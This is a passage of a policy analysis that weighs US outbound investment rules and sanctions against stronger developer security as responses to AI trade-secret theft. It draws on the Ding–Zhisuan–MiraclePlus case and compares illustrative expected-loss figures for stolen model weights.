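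If the outbound rule had been in force in 2023, it would probably have made no difference. Ding finished most of the copying six months before he signed the deal with MiraclePlus, so a ban on the investment would have come too late to stop him. The prospect of funding may have encouraged him, but that prospect did not depend on Americans. MiraclePlus grew out of the Chinese branch of Y Combinator, an American start-up investor, but had been independent since 2019. In *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), OFAC, Treasury's sanctions office, gives English names for two MiraclePlus funds that describe them as "RMB" funds, meaning funds in Chinese currency, but does not identify their investors. The outbound rule could have applied to an American's commitment of more than $2 million to one of these funds, but only if Zhisuan's work was covered.

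It is not clear that Zhisuan was the kind of company the rule covers. It planned to make software that manages large groups of chips. AI models run on such software, but the software itself need not use a model, so it may not count as an AI system. The rule separately prohibits investment in companies that build very powerful supercomputers, which might have applied once Zhisuan tried to do what Ding had promised. According to Rhodium Group, the 2026 proposal covers more of the technology in AI data centres, but the additions it lists are mostly optical parts, chips and the connections between machines.

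Sanctions are a more direct response. On 19 October 2026, three days before Treasury proposed the new outbound rule, the State Department imposed them on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three connected entities. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) reports that the department accused Zhisuan of taking part in or benefiting from the theft, and MiraclePlus of providing support connected to it. The sanctions block the companies' property in the United States and bar Americans from buying significant amounts of their shares or debt. China's commerce ministry objected, saying the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets.

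These sanctions punish particular companies for theft, so other companies can avoid them by not stealing. A general ban on Americans buying private shares in any Chinese AI developer would weaken one part of this deterrent, because honest developers would lose that money too, and the threat of losing it would no longer discourage theft. Developers would still have reason to fear the block on their property and payments, and companies with listed shares could still lose American buyers.

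Ding's search for capital also helped to expose him. Google caught him uploading more files from China on 2 December 2023, but he told an investigator that he only wanted a record of his work. On 8 December he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Google discovered his earlier uploads around 29 December, after it learned that he had appeared at the MiraclePlus conference as Zhisuan's chief executive. Founders have to tell investors what their company can do, and some investors may pass that on. This is a small argument for having American investors involved, although a single case cannot show how often it would help.

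### Compared with spending on security

The table uses the formula to compare capital limits with better security at the American developers. Its starting values are the same invented ones as before.

| Change | A | S | V | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 25% | $1 billion | $100 million |
| Weights worth 5% less to the taker | 40% | 25% | $950 million | $95 million |
| The same, and attempts rise by a tenth | 44% | 25% | $950 million | $104.5 million |
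| Developer halves the chance of success | 40% | 12.5% | $1 billion | $50 million |

A developer can match a 5 per cent fall in V by stopping just one in twenty of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. Some measures that could do this are cheap. Google, for example, already kept records of Ding's file transfers. If it had searched them as soon as it questioned him, it would have found the earlier uploads about three weeks sooner, before he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer.

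Weights are easier to guard than the documents Ding took. A terabyte is too large to paste into a note-taking application, and a company can limit how fast data leaves its servers without inconveniencing researchers who only need to read a design document. Better security also works against every attacker, including criminals, other governments and employees with no connection to China. It may lower A too, because attackers have less reason to take the risk when they are unlikely to succeed.

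Improving security enough to halve S could be very expensive for a developer whose most likely attacker is a capable state, and strict access rules slow research. Attackers who cannot reach the weights may turn to distillation instead.

The outbound rule is cheap by comparison, at least in paperwork. At Treasury's estimate of $11,000 to $26,000 per notification, the first 100 or so cost investors about $1.1 million to $2.6 million, not counting the profits they gave up on deals they dropped. If the rule reduced the expected loss by $5 million a year, it would be good value. But the $5 million figure assumes the largest plausible loss of Chinese funding, no increase in attempts to steal weights and no widening of the capability gap. The value of security spending doesn't depend on those assumptions, and the developer can test whether it works by hiring people to try to break in.
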